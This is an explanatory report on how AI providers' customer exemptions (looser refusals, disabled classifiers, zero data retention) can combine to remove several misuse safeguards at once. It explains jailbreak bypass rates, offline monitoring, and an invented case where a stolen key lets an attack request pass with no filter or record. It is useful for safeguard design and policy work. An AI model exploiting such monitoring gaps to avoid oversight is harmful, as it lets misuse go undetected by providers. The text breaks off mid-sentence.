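# Customer exemptions that remove several AI safeguards at once

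## What safeguards surround a hosted AI model, and what does an exemption change?

A hosted AI model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls. Customers don't get a copy of the model. They send it requests, usually through an application programming interface (API, a channel that lets one program call another), and receive answers the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, sell access to their models like this, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon do so through their cloud platforms. Because every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can add protections against misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes such safeguards in its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* as technical measures that developers take to stop users from getting harmful information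 or actions from their systems.

Providers grant exemptions, which weaken or switch off a protection for a particular customer. A bank may need one because it has no right to let another company store its clients' records. A security firm that hospitals hire to look for weaknesses in their networks needs a model that will discuss breaking into networks. Customers usually qualify through a status, such as a type of contract, an approval or membership of a programme. Most exemptions have a sound reason. Correlated exemptions, which tend to go to the same customers because they rest on the same status or decision, are harder to judge, and how much they matter depends on how the protections work together.

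### One request, three layers

If someone asks a hosted model for a working attack on a hospital's records system, three layers of safeguards apply to the request: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection followed by disruption of the threat. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's post about the safeguards on its Astra model, lists all three.

Refusal training is the safeguard built into the model itself. Developers use feedback from human raters or other AI systems to teach the model to decline requests like this one. It acts on the current conversation as the model writes its answer, and needs no stored data or staff. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes it as the first line of defence against misuse, but not yet robust enough to prevent all of it. OpenAI reports that on its set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get round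 a model's protections), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed to refuse about one in twelve.

The next layer is a classifier, a separate automated filter that checks the prompt, the answer or both and can block them. Such filters are now standard on the most capable models, according to the Gemini paper. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built its classifiers for Claude Opus 4. Staff sorted uses of the model into prohibited, permissible but close to a threat, and clearly permissible. They generated artificial prompts and answers for each group, then trained language models on those examples to block only the prohibited uses. These classifiers run in real time, so they have to be fast and use little compute. Their scope can also be narrow. At launch, Anthropic's covered only biological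 weapons and would not have blocked the hospital request. The filters on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, also cover cybersecurity. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, when one of these filters is triggered, the system either refuses or hands the request to a less capable model and tells the user about the switch.

If the model answers and no filter blocks the answer, the remaining safeguard is retrospective monitoring, in which software or people analyze stored traffic to find misuse after it happens or across many requests. Microsoft has described the steps for Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models.

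1. Classifiers tag harmful content in prompts and answers and rate its severity.
2. Algorithms score the customer's pattern of use, taking account of how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts.
3. Flagged material may go to a second review, normally by a language model. If the automated review is not confident enough, an authorised employee may read the material.
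4. Once the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can end in suspension.

Monitoring comes too late to stop the hospital request itself. But Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that offline monitors perform better than real-time filters because they don't face the same limits on computing time. They can also detect patterns that appear only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the examples of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work, and of espionage and data extortion campaigns.

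All this requires stored traffic, and human review also requires permission to read it. Anthropic treats storage and permission separately. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations it retains for its most capable models, and when an approved reviewer opens one, the access is recorded in a log that the reviewer cannot alter.

| Layer | Works on | Acts | Needs | Matching exemption |
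|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation in front of the model | While the model writes | Nothing beyond the trained model | A model that refuses less |
| Classifiers | A prompt or answer, sometimes the model's internal activity | In real time | Computing power and speed | A loosened or disabled filter |
| Retrospective monitoring | Many requests together | After the answer has gone out | Stored traffic and, for human review, permission to read it | Zero data retention, or no human review |

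The layers also depend on one another. Microsoft's pattern scores start from classifier signals. Anthropic uses its offline monitors to measure how often its real-time classifiers fail, and trains the classifiers against newly found jailbreaks within days to weeks. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more for accounts it assesses as higher risk, and presumably bases that assessment partly on the account's past activity. So an exemption from one layer can weaken another that formally remains in place.

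### The exemption that matches each layer

An exemption from refusal training gives the customer a model that declines fewer requests. Providers mostly grant it through trusted access programmes, which give vetted customers fewer refusals and blocks in a sensitive field. One example is OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, for defensive security work. Vetting means checking a customer's identity, purpose and security before granting an exemption. It is not a safeguard layer, because it ends before the first request arrives.

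To exempt a customer from classifiers, the provider raises the threshold for blocking, narrows the filter's scope or turns it off. Anthropic's *System Card* for its September 2026 models describes one model released in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, with extra protections in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The company's 2025 account of its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 described a more limited exemption. Customers with an established relationship, a verified organisation, basic security and a clean record could have certain classifier actions lifted, while Anthropic kept monitoring their use and could switch the filters back on if it found misuse. That arrangement is sensible, but it depends entirely on monitoring, because Anthropic is much less likely to find misuse if the customer's traffic leaves no record.

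The effect of an exemption also depends on whether the provider turns the classifier off or only stops it from blocking. A classifier that no longer blocks can still send its verdicts to the monitoring system, but turning it off removes those verdicts and leaves any monitoring that starts from classifier signals with much less input.

Two exemptions apply to monitoring. The provider may agree not to store a customer's content, or it may agree that no person will read it. Microsoft warned that without human review its detection of abuse "may be less accurate". A customer can have the second exemption without the first. OpenAI now has such an arrangement, under which it keeps encrypted content for automated checks but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

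Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples, is a fourth kind of exemption. It belongs in the refusal training column because it can change what the model refuses. Unlike a filter exemption, which a provider can withdraw by changing a setting, fine-tuning leaves the customer with a different model.

### What zero data retention removes, and what survives it

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing, with stated exceptions that differ by provider.

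Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines zero data retention (ZDR) as not storing prompts or responses at rest once the company has returned the answer. Anthropic approves ZDR organisation by organisation. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy, and it may keep content where the law requires it. If its automated systems flag a session, it may also keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. ZDR does not cover some features that need storage to work. For example, Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days. The API does not block ZDR customers from using these features, but ZDR does not apply to the data they use with them.

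OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs hold prompts, responses and derived data such as classifier outputs for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can keep their content out of these logs through either Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. Both options have the same effect on misuse detection. The only difference is that ZDR also forces off a setting that would otherwise let some endpoints store responses for the customer's later use. OpenAI makes customers on either arrangement responsible for their users' compliance with its policies.

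The best-known exception at OpenAI concerns images. The company scans them on arrival and, if its classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, keeps the image for manual review even under ZDR, because the law requires it to report such material. OpenAI's documentation contains no standing exception for flagged text as broad as Anthropic's. However, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models from a particular customer, after written notice, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. From then on, it may keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. ZDR therefore offers somewhat different protections at the two companies. Anthropic may keep a flagged text prompt for two years, while OpenAI would normally keep no copy under its ordinary ZDR terms.

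ZDR leaves the other two layers in place, because neither refusal training nor a classifier that judges one exchange at a time needs stored data. When Anthropic began offering some customers temporary ZDR on its Fable models, it stated in *Covered Models* that real-time classifiers and enforcement would still apply to all traffic. ZDR does remove the comparison of one request with another. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing ZDR-compatible systems evaluate each interaction individually, while some serious risks may be visible only across several. OpenAI is testing an automated substitute. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models and allows ZDR only by express authorisation.

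Under Anthropic's terms, the only content kept under ZDR, apart from what the law requires, is content that an automated system flagged. Any harmful request that the classifier missed is therefore not kept. With ordinary retention, a slower and better monitor could review those requests later. Under ZDR, the third layer can only follow up on what the second has already caught, so it can no longer find what the second missed.

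### Why the layers are supposed to fail separately

Providers use several layers of safeguards because none is reliable alone. Computer Weekly reported that UK AISI found some way to bypass every system it tested. If one layer misses the hospital request, another may catch it, but layering helps only to the extent that the layers miss different requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, state the condition exactly. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful requests that get past two layers, and let ρ be the correlation between the two failures on the same requests. The share that gets past both is

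p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When ρ is zero, the failures are independent and the second term vanishes. Two layers that each miss one request in ten then let through one in a hundred together. If they always fail on the same requests (ρ = 1), they let through one in ten, and the second layer adds nothing. For values in between, the second layer adds some protection, but less than if the failures were independent. The formula assumes that both layers judge the same input, but real layers run in sequence and retrospective monitoring judges patterns, so the formula is more a way to think about layered safeguards than a measurement of them.

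There are reasons to expect ρ to be above zero. Many of the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed study wrap the same model, and an input that misleads the model may also mislead filters built on its behaviour. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found overlap even without an attacker. Each of seven monitors caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the model would refuse anyway than of those it would answer, and combining monitors did little to close the gap. Karne tested openly available models and monitors, so the overlap inside a commercial provider's system could be larger or smaller.

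When a single cause disables several protections at once, engineers call it a common-mode failure. For example, one flood might disable both a pump and its backup. Similar blind spots are one such cause, and an exemption that covers several layers is another. The exemption sets the miss rate of each disabled layer to 1 for every request from that customer, rather than slightly raising ρ, so nobody has to find a jailbreak to get past those layers. A provider's tests of its safeguards won't reveal this if the testers use an ordinary account.

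### A grid of statuses and layers

The grid below shows where exemptions overlap, with customer statuses as rows and safeguard layers as columns. The last row is for an invented company, Calder Security, which tests hospital networks for weaknesses. The other rows are simplified types of customer.

| Customer status | Refusal training | Classifiers | Retrospective monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API account | In force | In force | In force |
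| ZDR only | In force | In force | Classifier results and exceptions only |
| Vetted for a classifier exemption | In force | Lifted in one field | In force |
| Calder Security | Reduced for cyber requests | Off for cyber requests | Nothing to work on |

Calder reaches its position in three reasonable steps. It joins a trusted access programme, and the model stops refusing its questions about exploits. The cyber filter still interrupts paid work, so the provider turns it off. Then the hospitals insist that no outside company may store anything about their systems, so Calder obtains ZDR. At each step the provider considers one request affecting one layer and can point to the layers that remain.

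If a thief steals a Calder employee's access key and sends the hospital request through Calder's account, the model answers because the question is normal for this customer. The provider keeps no copy, and the exception for flagged content doesn't apply because no filter ran to flag it. If the filter had still run but without blocking anything, the provider would at least have a classifier result and, on terms like Anthropic's, perhaps the text itself. The only check was the provider's vetting of Calder, which did not cover the thief.

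The same row would be empty if one approval had granted all three exemptions together. But a provider that handles them separately has three chances to notice the problem, provided that whoever decides the third can see the first two.

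## Which exemptions do cloud platforms open to the same customers, and why?

Calder got its three exemptions one at a time. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also set separate terms for filters and logs, but Microsoft customers must pass the same eligibility test to apply for either exemption. Whether Google may log a customer's prompts depends on the type of contract. At Amazon, the terms depend mostly on which model the customer uses. None of the three changes refusal training through its general terms. Customers get exemptions from refusal training by joining a cybersecurity programme or fine-tuning a model.

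### Microsoft: two forms, one eligibility rule

Microsoft sells models through Foundry, a service on its Azure cloud, and calls the filters around them guardrails. Every customer can adjust how severe content must be before a guardrail blocks it. Customers need approval to turn guardrails partly or fully off, or to change abuse monitoring. Microsoft has a separate form for each request, but accepts either form only from customers and partners that belong to an eligible programme or have an account team, meaning Microsoft staff assigned to a particular customer, usually a large one.

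Microsoft may still turn down a customer that meets this rule, because it has additional requirements that it doesn't publish. Its older terms, in *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, required customers to declare every planned use and limited them to those uses. Customers who wanted to change filters or monitoring faced further restrictions on use. Most customers no longer have to register, and the current terms for the two exemptions don't mention restrictions on use, although the unpublished requirements may include some.

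Once Microsoft approves a customer for modified monitoring, it no longer stores the customer's prompts and answers for abuse review, and its staff no longer read them. Automated review may continue, but the software has to examine each prompt and answer as it passes through. If that review detects signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of further limits.

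If Calder held both approvals on Azure, some monitoring could therefore remain. How much it could detect depends on whether the classifier signals behind Microsoft's pattern scores continue when a customer turns the guardrails off, which Microsoft doesn't explain. If the signals continue, the two exemptions weaken different protections, but if they stop, turning off the guardrails also removes much of the information the monitoring uses.

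Microsoft warns that some of the most capable models may have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring, but doesn't name the models or give the criteria. It has no matching warning about guardrails. A managed customer might therefore get the guardrails turned off on an advanced model but fail to get monitoring changed, which would at least keep one safeguard in place where misuse could do the most harm. Under separate rules for previews of its generative AI features, Microsoft may store data and its staff may read flagged material unless the product's own terms provide otherwise.

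### Google: the contract decides who is logged

Google Cloud runs automated classifiers that look for abuse on most of its Gemini models. If they detect something suspicious, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised staff may read them. This applies only to customers on Google Cloud's standard online terms. Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract that larger customers typically negotiate, are exempt from prompt logging by default, without having to fill in a form or explain what they use the model for.

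Exemption used to depend on the method of payment. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, in September 2025 customers who paid by invoice were exempt from logging, other customers could apply for an exception, and logs were kept for up to 30 days. By August 2026 Google Cloud had moved the exemption to Master Agreement customers and extended the logging period to 90 days, but kept the application form. The current terms for these models no longer include the form, so customers on the online terms have no published way to avoid logging, while contract customers remain exempt.

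Google treats what it calls Google Frontier Models differently. It may log all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but it keeps the logs inside the customer's own cloud environment. Software turns the text into anonymised "shingles" (short overlapping fragments) and analyses patterns of use. The frontier terms don't allow Google staff to read the logs. Only the online terms do, so Master Agreement customers are exempt from human review here too. Google says this arrangement meets ZDR standards, but it uses the term loosely, because the content can be kept for up to 30 days. Unlike ordinary ZDR, though, the arrangement lets software compare one request with another.

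The only model currently in this category is a version of Gemini 4 Argon that Google labels "Cyber Permissive". The contract therefore exempts customers from human review when they use a model that is presumably more willing to help with hacking questions.

The contract doesn't have the same effect on other developers' most capable models. Google designates Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, as "Advanced AI". It keeps logs of every prompt and response for these models for up to 30 days, and someone with authority to bind the customer must accept this separately for each project. Some developers offer ZDR for particular models, but they have to approve it.

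It is harder to establish whether the contract also governs Google's filters. Gemini's configurable filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes two settings that stop them from blocking anything. "OFF" also stops them from returning scores, while "BLOCK_NONE" still gives the customer scores for how harmful each answer looks, so the customer can apply its own rules. Google restricts BLOCK_NONE and doesn't publish a criterion for access. Separate filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information stay on whichever setting the customer chooses.

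Developers who tried to use BLOCK_NONE without permission posted the resulting error message in two threads on Google's forums, *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings* and *Issue with LLM-specific metrics in Google Cloud Vertex AI Evaluation Framework*. According to the posts, customers could get access by having a Google account team put them on an approved list or by switching to monthly invoiced billing. If that rule was still in force in September 2025, when invoiced customers were also exempt from prompt logging, invoiced billing loosened two layers of safeguards. No source shows whether the rule still applied then, or whether a Master Agreement now gives access to BLOCK_NONE.

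Google Cloud confirms that the configurable filters are off by default on Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, although one list of settings in its documentation still gives a stricter default. A Master Agreement customer that keeps the default settings therefore has no configurable filtering and no prompt logging on ordinary Gemini models, and nobody at Google has approved that combination. Only the lack of logging counts as an exemption, since the filters are off by default for everyone. Refusal training, the fixed filters and Google's automated abuse detection still apply.

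### Amazon Bedrock: the model decides what is kept

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. Its general-purpose filters are an optional product, Bedrock Guardrails, which AWS advertises as blocking up to 88% of harmful content. Customers set up these filters themselves, so those who don't want them need no exemption. This doesn't apply to any filters that a developer builds around its own model.

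Bedrock's abuse detection belongs mostly to the monitoring layer. In June 2026 AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated process. Classifiers labelled prompts and answers, sometimes including those of fine-tuned models, with a type of harm and a confidence level, and AWS looked for recurring behaviour in the results. It blocked apparent child sexual abuse images, but otherwise used the process to find violations and follow them up with the customer. AWS did not store prompts or answers, and its staff could not read them, but it could share the classifier results with the models' developers.

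The rules now differ by model. Under the current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic to all OpenAI models except four open-weight ones for up to 30 days for automated checks. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS says it doesn't share the stored content with the models' developers, who also have no access to the accounts in which Bedrock runs their models. Only AWS staff could therefore notice misuse of Claude Fable by reading these logs.

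Customers choose a retention setting for each account or project. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock rejects requests to Claude Fable 5 if the customer has chosen no retention. To use the model, the customer must first choose a setting that permits human review. AWS keeps nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, whichever setting the customer chooses. Most models on Bedrock don't require human review.

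Customer status therefore matters only for models that require retention. Eligible customers can ask their AWS account team for ZDR, and AWS decides with the developer for each account and model. For Claude models, Anthropic decides. Customers eligible for its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme have ZDR on the Fable models on Bedrock until the end of 2026. Approval for one model doesn't carry over to the next, so ZDR on Bedrock is narrower than the exemption that comes with a Google contract.

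The grid for the three platforms looks like this.

| Platform and customer | Refusal training | Classifiers | Retrospective monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, ordinary customer | In force | Adjustable, but not off | Automated review, with storage and human review if needed |
| Azure, managed customer with both approvals | In force | Partly or fully off | Automated review possible; no storage or human review |
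| Google, online terms, ordinary Gemini model | In force | Configurable filters off by default; fixed filters on | Google may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, and staff may read them |
| Google, Master Agreement, ordinary Gemini model | In force | Same as the row above | Automated detection; no prompt logging by default |
| Google, Master Agreement, cyber-permissive Argon | Presumably reduced for cyber requests | Not settled | Automated analysis of 30-day logs; no human review |
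| Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | In force | Bedrock Guardrails optional | Automated detection; no stored content |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 | In force | Bedrock Guardrails optional | All traffic kept for up to 30 days; staff may read flagged traffic |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 with ZDR | In force | Bedrock Guardrails optional | No stored content |

### Who may apply, who is approved and who holds both

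It is easy to look at Microsoft's terms and conclude that its managed customers run models with neither filters nor logs. The terms support a weaker claim. Three findings are possible, and each needs different evidence:

- **Shared eligibility:** the same customers may apply for both exemptions. A provider's published rules are enough to establish this.
- **Joint approval:** one decision grants both exemptions. To establish this, someone would need to know how the provider handles applications.
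- **Joint holding:** customers actually have both exemptions at the same time. Only a count, or the provider's own records, can show how common that is.

Microsoft's terms make the same customers eligible for both exemptions, but each has its own form, which suggests that Microsoft doesn't approve them jointly. The same people at Microsoft may still decide both, or approval of one may make approval of the other more likely. Google's Master Agreement removes prompt logging, but no source shows that it also gives access to a restricted filter setting. The old invoiced-billing rule is the closest to joint approval on any of the three platforms, though the evidence that it covered filters comes from forum posts. On Bedrock, AWS's general terms have no filter approval to combine with zero data retention, because AWS's own filters are optional for everyone.

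None of the three companies discloses in its terms how many customers hold more than one exemption, or even how many hold one. Microsoft, at least, should be able to produce a count, because when it turns off storage for abuse monitoring, a property called ContentLogging appears on the customer's resource with the value "false". Customers can check this property on their own resources, but outsiders can't.

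Even without a count of customers who hold both exemptions, shared eligibility should increase the overlap. Suppose a platform has 10,000 customers, 200 of whom are eligible for both exemptions, and the provider approves 100 for looser filters and 100 for modified monitoring. If it picked each group at random from all 10,000 customers, about one would be in both (100 × 100 ÷ 10,000). Picking at random from the 200 eligible customers instead would put about 50 in both (100 × 100 ÷ 200). The eligibility rule raises the expected overlap fiftyfold, even though each group is chosen independently. In general, if a share *e* of customers is eligible, the rule multiplies the expected overlap by 1/*e*.

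The real overlap could be far from 50 customers. It would be zero if every eligible customer needed exactly one of the exemptions, and 100 if the same 100 customers needed both. The overlap depends on why customers apply and on whether a reviewer looks at the exemptions they already have.

### Why the same customers qualify

The same customers get several exemptions partly because they qualify for them through the same relationship with the provider. A provider can identify and contact a customer that has an account team, a negotiated contract or an invoiced account. In the forum thread about Gemini's settings, one participant suggested that invoiced billing gave Google a legal entity to hold responsible. It is sensible for a provider to want that before either loosening a filter or giving up logs.

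But these relationships are poor evidence of how a customer will use the model. According to the same thread, a business had to be at least a year old and expect to spend $40,000 a year on Google Cloud to get invoiced billing. Participants wanted looser filters for games, including one whose characters could not flirt without triggering a block. One developer's company was too new and spent too little to qualify. A much larger customer with a riskier use would have met both conditions. Neither condition tests how well a company protects its access keys, which would have mattered in Calder's case.

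A single gate has some merit, because staff who know a customer well are in a good position to notice that its second request would leave it without logs as well as filters. But they also have a commercial reason to keep the customer happy. Microsoft doesn't explain in its public terms what part, if any, the account team plays in the decision, so it's unclear which effect is stronger.

Exemptions also coincide because providers often grant them to an organisation or account instead of for a particular use. Microsoft turns off storage for an approved Azure subscription. Under its August 2026 terms, Google stored no prompts from an approved cloud account. To ask Google to remove some automated filters from its agent-building tools, an authorised representative files the *Agents Safety Filter Allowlist Form* on behalf of the whole customer, though the form asks about use cases.

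Suppose a hospital group gets modified monitoring because one program summarises patients' records. If it later runs a public chatbot under the same subscription, the chatbot's traffic is also exempt from human review, although the reason for the exemption doesn't apply to it. If the hospital then gets approval to turn off the guardrails for the chatbot, the chatbot will have neither human review nor guardrails, even though each exemption had its own justification. A narrower approval would prevent this. Google's current terms for Advanced AI models attach zero data retention to approved projects, and on Bedrock a customer can confine permission for human review to one project.

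Confidentiality is the main reason customers seek exemption from monitoring. Microsoft offers modified monitoring to customers who process highly sensitive data, or who don't want or don't have the right to let Microsoft store their prompts and have staff read them. Hospitals, banks and law firms have duties of confidentiality, and many are also large enough to have an account team or a negotiated contract. These duties give them a good reason to want the monitoring exemption, but no reason to want looser filters.

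The reason is the content these customers work with. In a post for public-sector customers, AWS lists the models' own safety behaviour, the developers' usage policies and Bedrock's abuse detection as separate safeguards, and points out that they can't tell malicious intent from a legitimate need. Its examples are police analysts reviewing threats and healthcare providers processing notes from crisis interventions. The same few sentences in a note about a patient's suicide attempt could lead the model to refuse, a filter to block the answer and the monitoring software to flag the exchange.

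The last of these links the filter problem to the confidentiality problem. On Microsoft's default terms, and on Google's online terms for ordinary Gemini models, staff can read only what automated checks have flagged. An accountancy firm's prompts may be confidential, but they will rarely trigger those checks. A crisis service's confidential prompts look harmful to a classifier, so they are among the most likely to be read by a reviewer. Turning off the filter would let the service do its work but might not keep its patients' notes private, so on Azure it would have good reason to submit both forms for the same program.

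## Can a verified security or biology customer also have no data kept?

The crisis service on Azure had reason to submit both forms because its work is confidential and also sounds harmful. Security teams and biology laboratories also need answers to questions that sound dangerous, and they often can't let anyone else hold the material behind those questions, such as a list of a bank's unfixed security flaws or an unpublished drug design. Anthropic and OpenAI run trusted access programmes for these customers, and each has had to decide whether a customer who gets fewer refusals or blocks may also have ZDR.

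Anthropic and OpenAI both allow some verified customers to have no data kept. Anthropic first ruled this out and later made an exception. OpenAI treats verification and having no data kept as separate requests, with an extra condition for its newest cyber model. Both companies rewrite these terms every few months, so it matters which version applies.

### Anthropic's rule in April and July 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided the cyber work its filters blocked into two groups. One was activity that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or copying data out of a network in bulk. The other was dual-use work, which both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building offensive tools. Security professionals could apply to the free Cyber Verification Program (CVP) to have the blocks on dual-use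 work lifted, but the blocks on malicious activity still applied to members.

In April, Anthropic told organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) in its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, that they were "not currently eligible". By July they could join, but only by turning on data retention in a separate workspace, a division of their account with its own settings. The rest of their traffic could stay under ZDR.

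The April rule made a bank choose between the two exemptions for the whole organisation. The July rule let the bank have both, but not for the same request. The July rule protects against misuse nearly as well, because every request that goes through fewer filters still leaves a record. But the customer has to let Anthropic store its security work, which is probably some of the most sensitive text it produces.

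LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade press, summed up the programme that Anthropic relaunched in October as closer surveillance in exchange for access without the filters. By then, some customers no longer had to accept the surveillance.

### Three tiers and an exception

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the CVP with Project Glasswing, which had given access to its Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the new programme's three tiers.

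Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real, and both organisations and individuals can apply. Red Team Access, which only organisations can have, adds penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) and exploit development. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight operating systems, and Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), existing Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for the models they already use.

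Anthropic tested how far each tier loosens the filters. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each of ten challenges per setting. Help Net Security reported the results.

| Access | Attempts that the filters blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
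| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate with no safeguards as 67.6%. The Red Team rate was 68%, so on this benchmark the filters made no measurable difference to an approved red team. Refusal training didn't prevent those 34 successes either. Penetration testers pay for this capability, but the filters still block some actions in this tier, including deploying ransomware and other actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption. No attempt triggered those blocks, so the result doesn't show how well they work.

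Anthropic mostly presents the programme as an exemption from classifiers. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) offers members "reduced blocking classifiers", but under the programme's terms, approved users in every tier may still encounter both blocks and refusals from the model. So refusal training seems to remain in force, at least in part. ETV Bharat treats the figure for no safeguards as representing Specialized Access, but Anthropic's terms reduce cyber blocks without removing them all, and forbid extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in all three tiers.

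Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the programme so that it can watch for cyber misuse. But an organisation that is already exempt from retention on the Fable or Mythos models may use every model the programme covers with zero data retention (ZDR), as long as the work is internal. This was still the rule on 2 December 2026. Other ZDR organisations presumably still need a separate workspace with retention on.

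On the Fable models, a verified customer can have no data kept through the temporary ZDR that Anthropic gives eligible customers until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready. This exemption was unrelated to security testing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September, and the system stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. According to Help Net Security, the exception in the CVP also lasts until the system is ready.

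Anthropic's assurance that real-time classifiers would still cover traffic exempt from data retention was reasonable, because Fable has conservative cyber filters. But the CVP loosens the cyber filters for the same customer on other models. The assurance is much weaker for a customer who has both exemptions, and Anthropic publishes no extra requirements for applicants who will have both.

Different parts of the company may also handle the two requests. Customers apply for the CVP through a verification portal, while Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, which covers its coding tool, directs requests to the sales or account team. Unlike the provider in the Calder example, Anthropic noticed the overlap and wrote a rule for it.

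One argument for the exception is that a log of an organisation's unrepaired weaknesses would be valuable to a thief, so a bank has a security reason as well as a legal one for not wanting a copy elsewhere. The exception is also temporary and covers only customers that Anthropic has vetted. But these customers could have used a separate workspace, like everyone else in July, and Anthropic doesn't explain why that was no longer enough. Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, but it will see much less of that activity when nothing is stored.

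### What counts as internal work

The restriction to internal work excludes work for clients. Anthropic defines internal use as security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and external use needs a separate approval. A firm can get that approval as a managed service, where its staff use the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A firm can also build the model into a defensive product, as long as its users can't direct the model and data retention is on. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model.

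Calder tests hospitals' networks, so its work is external. It could get Red Team Access and then approval as a managed service, but the ZDR exception wouldn't cover that work. Under Anthropic's current terms, Calder therefore couldn't complete its third step, so a thief who used its key for the hospital request would leave a record.

By contrast, a large hospital group that tests its own network with its own red team can have Red Team filters and ZDR for the same requests if it already has the retention exemption. Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers in industries including financial services, healthcare and telecoms. Big companies in those industries are also the most likely to employ a red team. Confidentiality and size give them a reason to want both exemptions and a chance of getting them, as they did for the Azure customers.

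Internal use also includes bug bounty research, in which people look for flaws in other companies' software for a reward, if the organisation does it independently and not for a client. An exempt organisation can therefore examine software it doesn't own, with fewer filters and no stored record, within the programme's rules.

Individual researchers can't get the same combination. Those on consumer plans get Defense Access at most, and Anthropic already keeps the inputs and outputs of consumer accounts. The programme's most closely watched members are therefore those who can do the least with it. Anthropic keeps a record of what an independent bug hunter does under strong filters, but may keep none of what a bank's red team does with hardly any filters. Anthropic knows far more about the bank, which is an argument for trusting it.

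### The Amazon Bedrock case

In July the CVP wasn't available on Amazon Bedrock. Since October the terms have listed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a requirement there. Anthropic also explains in the terms that Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default. For now, only organisations with a data retention exemption can join on Bedrock. The safeguards requirement and the exemption requirement are consistent if the exemption is an interim substitute for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as the September announcement suggests.

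Suppose two banks on Bedrock both pass Anthropic's checks. One agrees to have its traffic stored and reviewed, and the other has a retention exemption. Anthropic can't admit the first bank because nobody can yet carry out the review, but it can admit the second because that bank doesn't need one. The rule is consistent, but the result is perverse, because a requirement meant to ensure that members with fewer filters are monitored leaves only members whom Anthropic has exempted from monitoring.

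Microsoft's terms show only that the same customers may apply for two exemptions. Under Anthropic's terms, however, anyone who uses the CVP on Bedrock must have an exemption from retention as well as one from cyber filters. The terms don't show how many such customers exist, and there may be very few.

When Anthropic says Bedrock can't support the review, it probably means that its own reviewers can't do it there, because AWS doesn't share stored content with the models' developers, though AWS's own staff may already read flagged traffic to Claude Fable. Google Cloud's arrangement supports this reading, since customers who want the programme there have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. Bedrock seems to have no equivalent yet.

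The first bank has other options, such as Claude Platform on AWS, where all three tiers are available and Anthropic handles retained data under the same controls as on its own API. Moving a security team from one AWS service to another may take some work, but the bank wouldn't have to give up the programme or ask for an exemption it doesn't want.

What protects the second bank's account depends on its tier. The protections would be these:

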